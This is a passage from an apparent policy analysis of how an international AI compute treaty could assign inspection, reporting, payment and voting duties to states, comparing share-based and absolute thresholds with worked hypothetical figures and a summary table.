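With an expiring list, C's inclusion would depend on the luck of timing. If the members drew up a three-year list during year 3, they would use data from year 2, when C's share was 3.9%. C would then stay off the list until the end of year 6. If its data centres had opened a year earlier, it would have been on the list throughout.

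The LDC procedure would be even slower. With reviews every three years, C would pass the test in year 3 and again in year 6, and its duties would start in year 9. Annual reviews with three months' notice would keep the protection of a second test but bring C in during year 5, even with several months for checking the data.

All four designs in the table leave out D, whose share falls every year. Yet D has about three million H100-equivalents in year 5, more than seven times what it started with. Changing the windows or margins would not fix this, because the problem comes from using a share.

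### Matching designs to duties

An absolute threshold for inspections would include D. If the treaty set it at 500,000 H100-equivalents, 5% of the world total in year 0, C and D would both reach it in year 1. The treaty could still name the largest powers, so that a disputed count could not release them from inspections. Notice should be short, and members should not be able to overturn a result by vote, because the state with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to lobby. As the upper tier grew, inspectors would have to concentrate on the largest or most suspicious sites.

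Reporting should not depend on a state's tier. Officials can tell that a state has crossed a threshold only if it was already reporting while below it, and they need every state's figures to calculate the world total. A low minimum could exempt states with only a few chips from reporting.

**Payments** are the best use for a share. Averaging makes the bills less erratic, but it also makes slow-growing states subsidise fast-growing ones. With a budget of $1 billion in year 3, C would pay $44 million on its three-year average instead of $73 million on its current share. B would pay about $19 million more than on its current share, and D would pay almost twice as much. A treaty could correct this by crediting B and D in later years. It could also exempt a basic amount of compute per person, adapting the income line in Greenhouse Development Rights, so that a poor country would not be charged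 for its first data centre. Legislatures will probably want some control over these sums, so a scale that expires, or a formula with a rejection vote, suits payments better than inspections.

A country's votes should not increase with its share of compute, for the same reasons the nuclear treaty's drafters chose a fixed cutoff date. Members could have equal votes, or a council could have fixed seats for a few named states and elected seats for the rest.

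| Duty or privilege | Design | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Named core plus an absolute threshold | Notice of about three months; slow exit |
| Reporting | All parties above a small minimum | Every 90 days |
| Payment | Share averaged over three years | Adopted for a fixed term, with increases phased in |
| Voting | Equal votes or a closed list | Changed only by amendment |

Using several methods makes a treaty harder to understand, and governments have to understand a treaty before they can defend it at home. The multi-stage researchers reduced the number of stages in their proposal because they thought the original was probably too complex to negotiate. But the four rows here could share one register of chips, and only payments would need an annual calculation of shares.
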